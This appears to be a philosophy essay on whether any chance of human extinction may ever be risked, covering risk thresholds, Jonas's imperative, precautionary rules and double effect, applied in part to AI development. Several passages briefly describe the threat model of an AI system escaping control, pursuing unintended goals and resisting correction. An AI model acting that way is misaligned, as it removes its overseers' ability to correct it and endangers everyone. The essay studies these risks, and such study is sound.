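Multi-part utilities do not solve Huemer's problem by themselves. Suppose that using a new vaccine carries a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction, and that withholding it carries none but lets a million people die of disease. Using it has the value (−0.00000001, 0) and withholding it has the value (0, −1,000,000). Withholding is better because its first number is higher. The result is still zero tolerance whenever one option carries no chance of extinction, since every option that carries any chance is worse. Lee-Stronach and Smith therefore add a rule that lets agents ignore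 small enough chances, though they define "small enough" differently.

The second device has a drawback, which Barrington (2022) illustrates in *Deontological decision theory* with a choice between two cars. If the chance of a fatal crash is small enough to ignore in both cars, a driver who ignores it has no reason to pick the safer one, even if it is thousands of times safer and costs no more. Similarly, a government that applied the device to extinction could be indifferent between two experiments because both risks fall under the limit, even though one is far more dangerous.

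#### Limiting what other goods can add up to

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities using orthodox expected utility theory, which requires continuity. They put an upper bound on the total value of the lesser goods. Each further unit of wealth or health adds some value, but less than the one before, and the total never reaches the bound.

Suppose that extinction has a value of −99,000 and that all other benefits together must be worth less than 1,000. No benefit can then outweigh certain extinction. Let *b* be the benefit of an act that has a probability *p* of causing extinction. The act is worth doing only if

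(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × 99,000.

Since *b* is below 1,000, this is impossible when *p* is 1% or more. Multiplying ordinary finite values thus produces a risk threshold.

This model also handles agglomeration well. Suppose either of the two 0.8% acts would bring a benefit of 900. One act alone has an expected value of about +101. Both together bring a benefit below 1,000 and a risk of about 1.6%, so their expected value is below −593. The second act is therefore wrong if someone has done the first. Huemer's principle does not apply, because neither act is right "whether or not" the other takes place.

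Smith objects, however, that the bound gives different weight to the wellbeing of different people. Curing the billionth person of a disease counts for almost nothing compared with curing the first, although the illness is just as bad for both.

Barrington shows that having several ranks of value can lead to strange results. Suppose saving lives ranks above saving money, and the total value of each is bounded separately. The first life saved is worth 1 million units, all lives saved are together worth at most 5 million, and a dollar is worth one unit. The head of a charity is about to approve a plan that will save 5 million people. He can also save one more person by driving a cleaner car to work, which costs an extra dollar. After the first life, the other 4,999,999 are worth less than one unit each on average, and the extra life is worth even less. He should therefore keep the dollar, which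 defeats the purpose of ranking lives above money.

The bound is also as arbitrary as a stipulated threshold, because the mathematics doesn't determine how much the other goods could be worth. If they could be worth up to 10,000 instead of 1,000, the highest permissible chance of extinction would rise from 1% to about 9%.

#### Removing the worst options first

Under Barrington's own theory, filtered maximization, an agent first rejects every act whose expected "duty value" is too low, and then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Duty value is a separate score for how well an act meets the agent's duties. In Barrington's illustration, killing one person has a duty value of −10 million and the cut-off is an expected duty value of −1,000, so an act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person is impermissible, whatever its benefits. Risks that pass the first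 step still count in the second, so a driver has a reason to take the safer of two cars.

One of his examples is a car whose battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons. Crashing it would kill all 8 billion people. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 million, driving the car has an expected duty value of −8 billion, far below the cut-off. With the same figures, the highest permissible chance of killing everyone is 1 in 80 trillion. This is much stricter than a 1% limit because the cut-off effectively applies to expected deaths. A defender of the theory could treat extinction as a separate duty with its own cut-off, but would then have to justify that cut-off too.

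The theory conflicts with several principles of rational choice, three of which Barrington discusses. One is the independence axiom, which implies that a possibility common to two options should not affect which is better. Under filtered maximization, a shared risk can affect which is better by pushing one option past the cut-off while leaving the other just inside it. Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this. He is less sure about violating dominance, the principle that one should not choose an act if another would turn out better whatever the facts are.

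Barrington finds the third violation hard to justify. Under a 1% limit, an act with a 99% chance of causing extinction is plainly impermissible. But suppose someone decides to toss seven coins and perform the act only if they all land heads. The plan's chance of causing extinction is about 0.8%, which is under the limit, so a large enough benefit would justify it. He doubts that any absolutist who tolerates small risks can avoid this result.

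Filtered maximization does not help with agglomeration either, since two acts that each carry a 0.8% risk pass a 1% filter separately but fail it together. Barrington also leaves open what to do when the filter removes every option, which could easily happen with extinction. If the safest way of deflecting an asteroid carried a 2% risk of extinction, a 1% filter would remove both that option and the option of letting the asteroid hit.

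#### Deriving a threshold from dominance

The thresholds so far depend on numbers that someone has to choose. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because it is just as likely to pay at least $1 and is the only one that can pay $2. There seems to be no reason to choose a dominated option.

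In Tarsney's example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. The same reasoning applies to a technology that may cause extinction. Suppose that complying with an absolute duty is better than any ordinary benefit, and violating it is worse than any ordinary loss. The possible results, from worst to best, are causing extinction, not building the technology when it would have been safe, building it safely, and not building it when it would have killed everyone. The table gives the chance of a result at least as good as each of these.

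| Result at least as good as | Refrain, *p* = 50% | Build, *p* = 50% | Refrain, *p* = 49% | Build, *p* = 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing extinction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refraining when it was safe | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Building it safely | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Refraining when it was deadly | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

At 50%, refraining does at least as well in every row and better in two, so it dominates. At 49%, building is slightly more likely to give a result at least as good as a safe technology, so neither option dominates. In simple cases, then, dominance rules out an act that has at least a 50% chance of violating an absolute duty. The threshold can be lower if the agent is also unsure how large the benefit will be, and in one of Tarsney's examples it is 40%.

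A 49% chance of extinction is absurdly high. Tarsney admits that such a threshold is implausible for serious duties, and says that absolutists may add stricter principles. For extinction, nearly all of the limits on acceptable risk would have to come from those principles. The argument also depends on treating a narrow escape as the best possible result. If refraining were only as good as the status quo, building would always have some chance of a better result, and refraining would not dominate even at a 99% chance of extinction. Tarsney notes that when an agent has enough background uncertainty about how good the options are, this assumption becomes unnecessary and the threshold can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

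Tarsney answers the agglomeration problem by assessing each choice separately. A combination of acts is permissible if its parts are, so both acts that carry a 0.8% risk may go ahead. He concedes that, with a 1% limit, this approach forbids a single act that carries a 1.6% risk but permits two separate choices that add up to the same risk.

He also sets out a series of cases that challenges any absolutist who tolerates small risks. It starts with someone who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, it seems that a thousand people may each do the same, that one person may do it a thousand times, and that she may do it a thousand times at once by pressing a single button. The series continues in small steps until she knowingly kills ten people to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should reject the step that combines a thousand separate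 choices into one.

Assessing choices separately is harder to defend when the danger is extinction. In Tarsney's series, each act saves its ten people whatever happens in the others. But a thousand independent 1% risks of extinction would leave humanity about a 0.004% chance of survival, and extinction from any one of them would also destroy the benefits of all the other acts.

### When a risky act lowers the total risk

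None of these models implies the absolutist view that nobody may knowingly impose any chance of extinction. The threshold models permit some chances. The strict version of multi-part utilities forbids unnecessary ones, but it compares total probabilities of extinction and does not distinguish risks an agent creates from those that already exist.

Suppose that humanity faces a 3% chance of extinction from pandemics over the next century. A new technology would cut this to 1%, but has an independent 0.5% chance of causing extinction. Using it would lower the total risk from 3% to about 1.5%. Under a strict lexical rule that puts survival first, people must therefore use the technology, whereas an absolutist would forbid it because it could cause extinction.

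The two views differ because an absolutist constraint applies to the agent's own acts, while Smith's model treats lexical priority as a difference in the value of outcomes. Under Tarsney's test, a moral theory contains a constraint against some kind of act if it forbids the act even when doing it once would prevent several others of the same kind. For example, someone with a constraint against lying may not lie today, even to escape a situation in which they would certainly tell five equally serious lies.

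Suppose one state is preparing an experiment with a 3% chance of causing extinction, and a rival state can stop it only by sabotage that itself carries a 1% chance. The lexical rule requires the rival to carry out the sabotage. A constraint on the rival's own acts forbids it, although everyone, including the rival's own citizens, would then face three times the risk.

A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, and the usual explanation is that the patient would lose everything for the benefit of other people. That explanation doesn't apply to the sabotage, which lowers each person's chance of dying in an extinction from 3% to 1%. An absolutist who forbids the sabotage therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the total risk or on one person losing out to others.

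## Why did Hans Jonas hold that humanity's existence may never be put at risk?

Hans Jonas held in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing, and that nobody may gamble with its existence even when the odds are good. Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born philosopher who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. His book came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Theis (2019) writes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that it became a standard work for the environmental movement as people were becoming aware of ecological and nuclear dangers. But the argument applies to any technology that could end human life.

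### From ignorance to a prohibition

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) starts with a claim about knowledge. Earlier moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concerned people who lived at the same time and usually close by. Ordinary knowledge was enough to follow them, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared much later. A farmer in ancient Greece could plough a field every year without changing the earth as a whole. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, last a long time and add up. They also change the conditions under which people act next, so experience becomes a poor guide. People's ability to predict results therefore lags behind their ability to produce them. Jonas concludes that people with this much power have a duty to learn what they can and to recognise how much they do not know.

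Jonas writes that people should listen more to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of salvation (German edition, reprinted in Gabriel 2018, *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*). He adds this rule because ignorance alone does not favour caution, since someone who cannot predict a technology's harms usually cannot predict its benefits either.

This rule is about what to do, and people can follow it without believing the prophecy. Rendall compares it to buying fire insurance, which people do without expecting their houses to burn down. In an example he adapts from Weitzman, a policy costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000 after a fire. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. On the first adviser's figure, the policy is worth only $50 a year. But the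 weighted average of the two figures is 4.6 in 10,000, which makes the policy worth $230, so the owner should buy it.

The example shows that a gloomy forecast can deserve to decide the matter even when it is probably wrong, but not that it always should. If the policy cost $300, the owner should turn it down. Jonas wants the gloomy forecast to take priority whatever sacrifice that requires, so he needs a stake that nobody may ever risk.

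Jonas held that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action", in the English wording quoted by Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He did not object to people gambling with their own lives, so Achilles was entitled to choose a short, glorious life over a long, obscure one. But no generation owns humanity, so none may risk it to live better.

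The word "essence" makes the prohibition wider than a ban on risking extinction. Theis notes that Jonas also worried about biological engineering, which could let people redesign human heredity. A technology that left billions of people alive but unable to make choices would presumably violate the prohibition too. Jonas's concern is close to the idea of an existential catastrophe, but he focused on what human beings are rather than on how much they might still achieve. Rendall points out that the prohibition could cover a great deal, depending on what "essence" means. The ban on risking humanity's existence is clearer, and someone can accept it without accepting the rest.

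### An exception for averting a great evil

In another passage in Gabriel's selection, Jonas writes that averting the greatest evil can sometimes justify staking all of other people's interests for their own sake, but that bringing about the greatest good cannot. He adds that the great ventures of technology do not qualify, because people undertake them to keep improving on what they already have, not to save what exists or to end something unbearable.

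It is less clear whether the exception extends to humanity's existence. The passage is about other people's interests, whereas the prohibition on staking humanity contains the word "never". On a strict reading, a government may risk its whole country to resist an invader who would murder the population, but nobody may risk humanity for any reason. This reading fits Jonas's claim that the duty is unconditional. But it would also mean that the engineers in the asteroid case must let the asteroid hit rather than use even their safest method, which a duty to preserve humanity can hardly require.

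A more generous reading is that the asteroid has already put humanity at stake, and the engineers are only reducing the danger. The exception would then cover extinction risks that people take to avert larger ones. It would allow a technology that cut the total risk from 3% to 1.5%, but not one that added half a percentage point to make people richer.

For AI, a lot would depend on what the technology is for. A company that promises abundance is pursuing a good, so the exception does not apply. If a company instead claims its systems will prevent pandemics or nuclear war, it is appealing to the exception and would have to show that they lower the total risk. Medical research is harder to classify. Jonas was too quick to treat technology as mere improvement, since smallpox was unbearable and vaccination ended it. Many people would also call dementia unbearable. But dementia does not threaten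 to end humanity, and if any unbearable condition could justify risking everyone's existence, the prohibition would rule out almost nothing.

### Why humanity ought to exist

Theis reports that Jonas thought something that does not exist has no claim to exist. Jonas therefore rejected the common explanation that we have duties to the future because future people have rights.

*On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a doctoral thesis on Jonas, describes a problem with the view that duties to future people only concern how well they will live. On that view, a generation that leaves its descendants a depleted planet wrongs them, but one that ruins the planet so badly that nobody can be born wrongs no one. If a bad future became unavoidable, the duty not to harm future people might even require ensuring that nobody was born.

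The thesis also discusses Parfit's non-identity problem. A major economic policy affects who marries whom and when they conceive children, so within a century or two it determines which people exist. Those who inherit a depleted world cannot complain that a different policy would have been better for them, because under that policy they would never have been born.

Jonas avoids these problems by arguing from the value of humanity instead of from anyone's rights:

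1. If something is good in itself, and not merely useful to someone, it ought to exist.
2. Living things have purposes, since even the simplest organism works to stay alive, and being able to have purposes is good in itself.
3. Human beings are the only creatures known to be able to recognise what is good and take responsibility for it, so humanity in particular ought to exist.
4. Anyone who has power over something that ought to exist has a duty to preserve it.
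5. Modern technology has given people power over humanity's existence, so they have a duty to preserve it.

No step in Jonas's argument refers to a future individual, and it makes no difference to the argument whether extinction would prevent a billion lives or 10¹⁶.

The second step is the weakest. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes Jonas as calling purpose "infinitely superior" to purposelessness, and explains that Jonas based this on living creatures' preference for continuing to exist. But tapeworms also try to stay alive, and few people conclude that there ought to be tapeworms. An organism's efforts to stay alive show at most that its life matters to it.

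Many philosophers would object that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Jonas replied that this is true only if nature contains no value, which is the point in dispute. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* finds the reply inadequate because nature makes good and evil actions equally possible, so people cannot learn from facts about nature which actions are good. Jonas admitted that a duty towards what does not yet exist is hard to justify, and perhaps impossible to justify without religion.

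Someone can believe that humanity ought to exist without accepting Jonas's philosophy of nature. The larger difficulty is getting from this duty to the prohibition. If humanity ought to exist, people have a reason to make its survival as likely as possible. That reason favours sabotaging the rival state's experiment, but the prohibition would forbid the sabotage.

Jonas's account of responsibility does not close this gap. In the passage that Gabriel reprints, Jonas describes a responsible person as someone entrusted with other people's welfare, and he calls the use of power without regard to this duty a breach of trust. Trustees may not gamble a client's savings at a casino, but if the bank holding the savings is about to fail, they should move the money, even at some risk. The comparison supports a ban on gambling for gain, but it also supports the generous reading of the exception and gives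 no reason to forbid taking a risk that makes everyone safer.

### Which dangers count

Jonas did not mean to forbid every conceivable chance of extinction. In a passage Rendall quotes, Jonas gives priority to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", which he distinguishes from "mere fearful fantasies". This answers the objection that an absolute ban on risking extinction would forbid even crossing the street, since nobody has grounds for thinking that staying at home is safer for humanity.

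Rendall thinks the prohibition must apply to only a few dangers, or it would lead to paralysis. He includes thermonuclear war and climate change. Scientists can describe how greenhouse gases cause warming, and they have evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous. A harder case, adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster, is that television signals might attract visitors from space, who might destroy the earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are unlikely to cancel out exactly. Rendall does not dismiss the question, since familiarity with television does not show that it is safe, but he plainly does not regard the danger as well established.

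With this restriction, Jonas is not quite an absolutist. He sets a minimum standard for the evidence of a danger but no minimum for its probability, and a danger with a well-understood mechanism may be extremely improbable. Before the Trinity test, physicists could describe how the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Rendall thinks Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was right to take this possibility seriously even if its probability was only about three in a million. Jonas's rule would apparently have forbidden the test until someone had excluded the danger. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, so the scientists could no longer say they were trying to build the bomb before Hitler did.

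Rendall defends the prohibition without using Jonas's metaphysics. He treats extinction as a vast but finite loss, and argues that a simple ban on such gambles will produce better results than calculating the risk case by case. Laws against drunk driving work in a similar way. Some drunk drivers would get home safely, but letting drivers judge their own fitness to drive would be dangerous. A company that stands to profit from a technology is likewise a poor judge of the chance that the technology will kill everyone. Rendall points out that Jonas called his principle a "pragmatic rule", which suggests that Jonas partly saw it this way too.

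He also warns that humanity is bound to go extinct eventually if it keeps running even small risks. He cites a 10% chance of extinction per century from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. At that rate, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving for ten centuries. But the warning holds only if the risk does not shrink quickly enough. If the risk started at 10% and halved every century, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 81%.

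This defence explains why people should usually obey the prohibition, but not why they should always obey it. Suppose a vaccine would save a million lives but, on good evidence, had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. Even if extinction would take 10¹⁶ lives, the expected loss is only 10,000 lives. Someone who judges rules by their results would want an exception for this vaccine, unless people would abuse the exception to justify much worse gambles. Rendall's argument is therefore stronger as advice to institutions that might deceive themselves about risk than as a claim that it is always wrong to risk extinction.

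### Acting without probabilities

Rendall needs at least rough probabilities to compare the results of different rules. Other philosophers have asked when people may decide without them. One well-known rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is far too cautious, because nobody could then cross a road to buy bread. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits it to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which come from Rawls:

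1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Advanced AI meets the first condition fairly well because, as Häggström observed of GPT-5, nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. It meets the third if it could cause extinction. Whether it meets the fourth is disputed, but company leaders who give a substantial probability of catastrophe can hardly call the outcome unrealistic.

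Most of the disagreement will be about the second condition. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about getting new technology ten years sooner, but someone with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure may care about almost nothing else. Humanity gives up less by delaying AI than by renouncing it for good, but the people who die during the delay still lose everything they might have gained. Maximin also supports caution only if the cautious option has a better worst outcome, and the two options tie if humanity might go extinct with or without AI.

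Henry Shue, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), proposes a different test, which he developed for climate change. He argues that people should take precautions without waiting for a precise probability if three conditions hold:

1. The possible loss is massive.
2. The loss is likely enough to take seriously, because people understand how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up.
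3. The cost of prevention is not excessive, given the size of the possible loss and the other important demands on people's resources.

Extinction meets the first condition. The case that AI meets the second is weaker than the case that climate change does. Physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat and can measure how much is in the air. In the usual account of an AI catastrophe, a system more capable than people pursues goals they did not intend and stops them from correcting it. Some of the conditions for this are building up, since companies keep making their systems more capable and giving them more freedom to act. But nobody understands the later steps, from losing control of a system to human extinction, nearly as well as physicists understand warming.

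Whether the third condition is met depends on the precaution. Testing a system for longer before releasing it is a very small loss compared with extinction. Giving up advanced AI permanently could mean sacrificing a great deal, including medical advances that nobody would make otherwise. Shue's test therefore supports strong safety measures more clearly than it supports a permanent ban. Failing the test does not make a risk acceptable, because Shue describes when people must act without a probability estimate, and there may be other reasons to act.

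### When caution is dangerous too

Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. A country that closes its nuclear power stations to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which will kill people through pollution. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), objects to versions on which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify preventing it. He suggested that cutting emissions might cause an economic depression that leads to nuclear war. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Rendall also discusses, warns that people who treated such dangers as infinitely bad might start wars now to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the distant future.

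These objections are weaker against the restricted rules. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Rendall replies to Manson that scientists have good evidence that high emissions are dangerous, while nobody has comparable evidence that cutting them would cause a nuclear war. He answers Nordhaus in the same way, arguing that starting a preventive war is often more dangerous than not starting one. If technology one day produces so many well-grounded dangers that the prohibition becomes stifling, Rendall thinks the problem may be the technology rather than the prohibition.

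This reply works only when the evidence clearly favours one side. Suppose there is a well-grounded chance that an AI system will cause extinction, and also a well-grounded chance that an engineered pandemic will if the system is absent. Jonas's rule gives a bad forecast priority over a good one, but here both forecasts are bad, so people would have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, however uncertain their estimates.

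## Does it matter that the developers do not intend extinction?

Jonas's prohibition covers anyone who stakes humanity's existence for the sake of improvement, even if they hope that nothing goes wrong. An older approach in Catholic moral theology makes an absolute prohibition depend on what the agent intends, so that it doesn't condemn every dangerous act.

The doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even if it would be wrong to intend that harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may defend themselves with a blow that kills the attacker if they aim to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. The usual modern example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and the other bombs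 a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first pilot acts wrongly but the second may be acting permissibly, even if both kill the same number of people.

AI developers who worry about extinction look more like the second pilot. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman describing an AI system that doesn't care much about people either way, but wipes them out while pursuing another goal. Altman foresees this danger but does not intend it.

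### The four conditions

In a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, an act with a good effect and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

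Suppose a company trains a powerful AI system to speed up medical research and make people richer. The company knows there is some chance that the system will escape its control and cause extinction.

Training a system is not wrong in itself, so the company seems to meet the first condition. A critic could describe the same act as gambling with everyone's lives, which is not morally indifferent. But this description already assumes that the risk is wrong, which would make the other three conditions redundant.

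The company also meets the second condition, because its plan would succeed completely if nobody died. Regret alone would not be enough, because the pilot who bombs civilians may also regret their deaths even though his plan depends on them.

The third condition is even easier to meet, because extinction would not help to cure anyone and would leave no patients. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the more prominent route to extinction as AI systems escaping human control and pursuing goals that clash with human survival. Killing people might then be a means to the system's goals, but not to the company's.

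The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a stricter test, based on whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement. A company that released an unfinished system to learn from the accidents would be using the public in this way, even if it hoped the accidents would be minor. Quinn thought such acts need a larger benefit to justify them, but he did not think they were always wrong.

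The fourth condition is the difficult one. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine for severe pain while foreseeing that it could shorten the patient's life, but may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose, even if the only aim is to relieve pain. The probability of the harm matters as well as its size. Peter Cataldo, a recent writer on the Catholic tradition, includes how certain the bad effect is among the things to assess.

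Most versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful way to achieve the same end. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that agents must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm to others. A company would fail this requirement if a narrower system could produce the same medicines more safely, or if it skipped a month of testing to beat a competitor. It could fail even if its chance of causing extinction were one in a million. But if the safer method would delay a cure and patients would die in the meantime, the company has to weigh those deaths against the risk, which is again a question of proportion.

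### What the doctrine does for an absolutist

An absolutist who adopts the doctrine can limit the ban to intended extinction. As Huemer explains, almost any act has some chance of causing a given harm, but many acts have no chance of being an intentional harm. Someone who crosses a street doesn't intend to end humanity, so the ban doesn't apply. The engineers may deflect the asteroid by their safest method, because extinction isn't part of their plan and their reason is grave enough. For the same reasons, a state may sabotage its rival's experiment and so reduce everyone's risk from 3% to 1%.

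The disadvantage is that the ban no longer applies to the developers either. Because they do not intend extinction, whether they may proceed depends on whether the benefit is proportionate to the risk, and that requires a threshold. Nobody would think that a fixed benefit, such as a cure for dementia, justifies a 99% probability of extinction. If it justifies a probability of 10⁻³⁰, it must stop doing so somewhere in between. The limit may be higher for a larger benefit, and people may set it without calculating expected values, but it is still a limit on acceptable risk. An absolutist could reply that no benefit is ever proportionate to any chance of extinction, but that restores the original prohibition and its difficulty about crossing the street.

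Limiting the ban to intended extinction also has the odd result that it can forbid a tiny risk but not a much larger one. Suppose a man tries to kill everyone with a home-made virus that has a one-in-a-billion chance of working, while a company runs a 5% risk of extinction to develop medicines. The ban applies only to the man, although the company's act is 50 million times more likely to end humanity. A defender can say that the ban concerns how people may treat one another, and that trying to kill everyone is a uniquely terrible way to treat them. This is a good reason to condemn the man, but it gives little support to someone who became an absolutist because they believe extinction must not happen.

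### The two skiers

Huemer doubts that the doctrine protects even the absolute part of the theory from problems about risk. His first objection, which he credits to Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, is that people cannot be certain of their own intentions. If unconscious intentions might exist, there is some chance that any given agent intends harm without knowing it. Huemer grants that an absolutist can answer by banning only conscious intentions to harm.

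He thinks his second objection is more serious. Many absolutists forbid intentionally killing innocent people but allow killing someone who is wrongfully attacking others. A person who intends to kill someone may not know whether the target is innocent or a wrongful attacker.

Jackson and Smith describe a rescuer in this position, who can prevent two avalanches only by shooting the skiers about to start them. Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being unaware of the danger, and the rescuer accepts at most a 10% chance of killing an innocent person. She may shoot either skier alone, but if she shoots both, the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15.4% (1 − 0.92 × 0.92), which is over her limit.

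One reply, which Tarsney also gives, is to judge each shot separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* responds with a case in which the rescuer has only one bullet but can hit both skiers with it. Shooting would then be a single act with a 15.4% risk, which her rule forbids. Judging each shot separately therefore implies that she may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

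In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves a more general result about absolutists who judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. If they allow some risks of breaking a moral constraint and forbid others, they need some kind of cut-off, and they cannot always treat morally equivalent acts alike. He argues that other absolutists can avoid the problem, for example by comparing an act with its alternatives and forbidding any act that doesn't minimise wrongdoing.

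Aboodi, Borer and Enoch developed their limit on the risk to each individual in reply to this case. They argue that the prohibition on killing innocent people protects individuals. Each skier has an 8% chance of being wrongly killed, whether the rescuer shoots one skier or two, and however many bullets she uses. Endangering a second skier gives the first no additional complaint, so the rescuer may shoot both. This answer is convincing for the skiers, but not for repeated risks of extinction, which all fall on the same people.

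Huemer also considers whether absolutists could avoid the problem by defining the forbidden intention more narrowly, as an intention to harm someone innocent. The pilot who bombs civilians could then argue that he didn't care whether the victims were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To reject this defence, the absolutist has to say that it is wrong to harm people intentionally when there is good reason to believe they are innocent. But then the absolutist must decide how good the reason has to be, and faces Huemer's three options for lexical priority again.

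This objection is weaker against a ban on intended extinction, because anyone who tries to kill all human beings knows that many of them are innocent. But someone can still be unsure whether the outcome they intend would be extinction. Suppose someone plans to copy every human mind into a computer and then destroy the bodies. Humanity survives if the copies are the original people or count as their descendants, but otherwise the plan kills everyone. A planner who is 90% sure that the copies count knows what he intends to do, but there is a 10% chance that it is the forbidden act.

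### Threatening to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence involves a conditional intention to kill that AI development does not. A government that threatens to destroy an attacker's cities, and means it, intends to kill millions of civilians if the attack comes, even if it hopes never to use its weapons and believes the threat is the best way to prevent war. Such an intention can be wrong even when the condition is unlikely to be met. A man who has resolved to kill his neighbour if the neighbour ever goes to the police already has a wrongful intention, even if he expects the neighbour to keep quiet.

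An absolutist who forbids intending to kill innocent people should therefore condemn this kind of deterrence, however small the chance of war. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it could be right to form such an intention to prevent an attack, even though acting on the intention would be wrong. A government might bluff instead, but the officers who would launch the missiles probably have to believe the orders are real, so they would have the intention even if their leaders did not.

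Even this government intends only to destroy one country's cities. Human extinction would be a side effect, perhaps through the damage to the ozone layer that Schell described. Extinction would be part of the plan only if the government built a doomsday device that would kill everyone in response to an attack. A ban on intended extinction, if it covers conditional intentions, forbids the device even if the chance of its going off is one in a billion. An AI company doesn't plan to cause extinction under any condition, so the ban doesn't apply to it, even if its system is far more likely than the device to kill everyone.

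### People who would welcome a successor

Some people in AI think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. In *The future of AI*, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary strongly opposed to such views, quotes him as saying that human extinction would be OK if people really were holding the universe back. It also reports estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior. The commentary cites no survey for these figures, so they are weak evidence of how common the views are.

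Being comfortable with an outcome is also different from intending it. Sutton's remark about extinction is conditional, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that both AI and human flourishing could come from decentralised cooperation. Someone who thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity and declines to resist may only be predicting it. The ban on intended extinction applies to people who build a system so that it will replace humanity.

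Suppose two engineers do identical work on a system with a 5% chance of causing extinction. One hopes it will produce new medicines, and the other hopes it will replace humanity. Under the doctrine of double effect, the second engineer acts wrongly whatever the benefits, while the first acts wrongly only if the benefits are too small. Yet everyone else faces the same risk from both. Some critics conclude that intentions matter for judging the engineers, but not for deciding whether the work is permissible.

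Even a regulator who cared only about probabilities would want to know what the engineers intend. Their intentions would seem irrelevant to that regulator if the risk were fixed, but in practice engineers make many later decisions that affect it. Someone who wants humanity replaced has little reason to repair a dangerous fault and some reason to hide it.

The second engineer might insist that he only intends AI systems to have the Earth's resources and merely foresees that people will die without those resources. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what the agent intends that calling them side effects seems artificial, but there is no agreed way to tell which ones. Ordinary judgements about intention may be unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a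 result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. People who already object to AI development may therefore be too quick to say that developers intend its dangers.

AI Frontiers expresses more concern about utilitarians, who give the happiness of AI systems the same weight as human happiness. They might risk human extinction for a future with vast numbers of happy AI systems, while hoping that humanity survives. Their intentions could be as good as those of a developer who wants to cure dementia. They differ from most people about which benefits could justify the risk, and the doctrine of double effect does not settle that disagreement.

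### Recklessness

People can do serious wrong without intending any harm. In American criminal law, roughly, a person is reckless if they consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A court can convict a man of murder if he fires a gun into an occupied house for fun and kills someone, even if he hoped to miss everyone. Developers who had never thought about extinction might be negligent rather than reckless, but those who discuss it in public know that they are taking a risk.

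An example from Jackson shows that even a kind intention is no excuse. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will almost cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A. If she prescribed B and it happened to cure him, people would still blame her, even though she only intended to help him.

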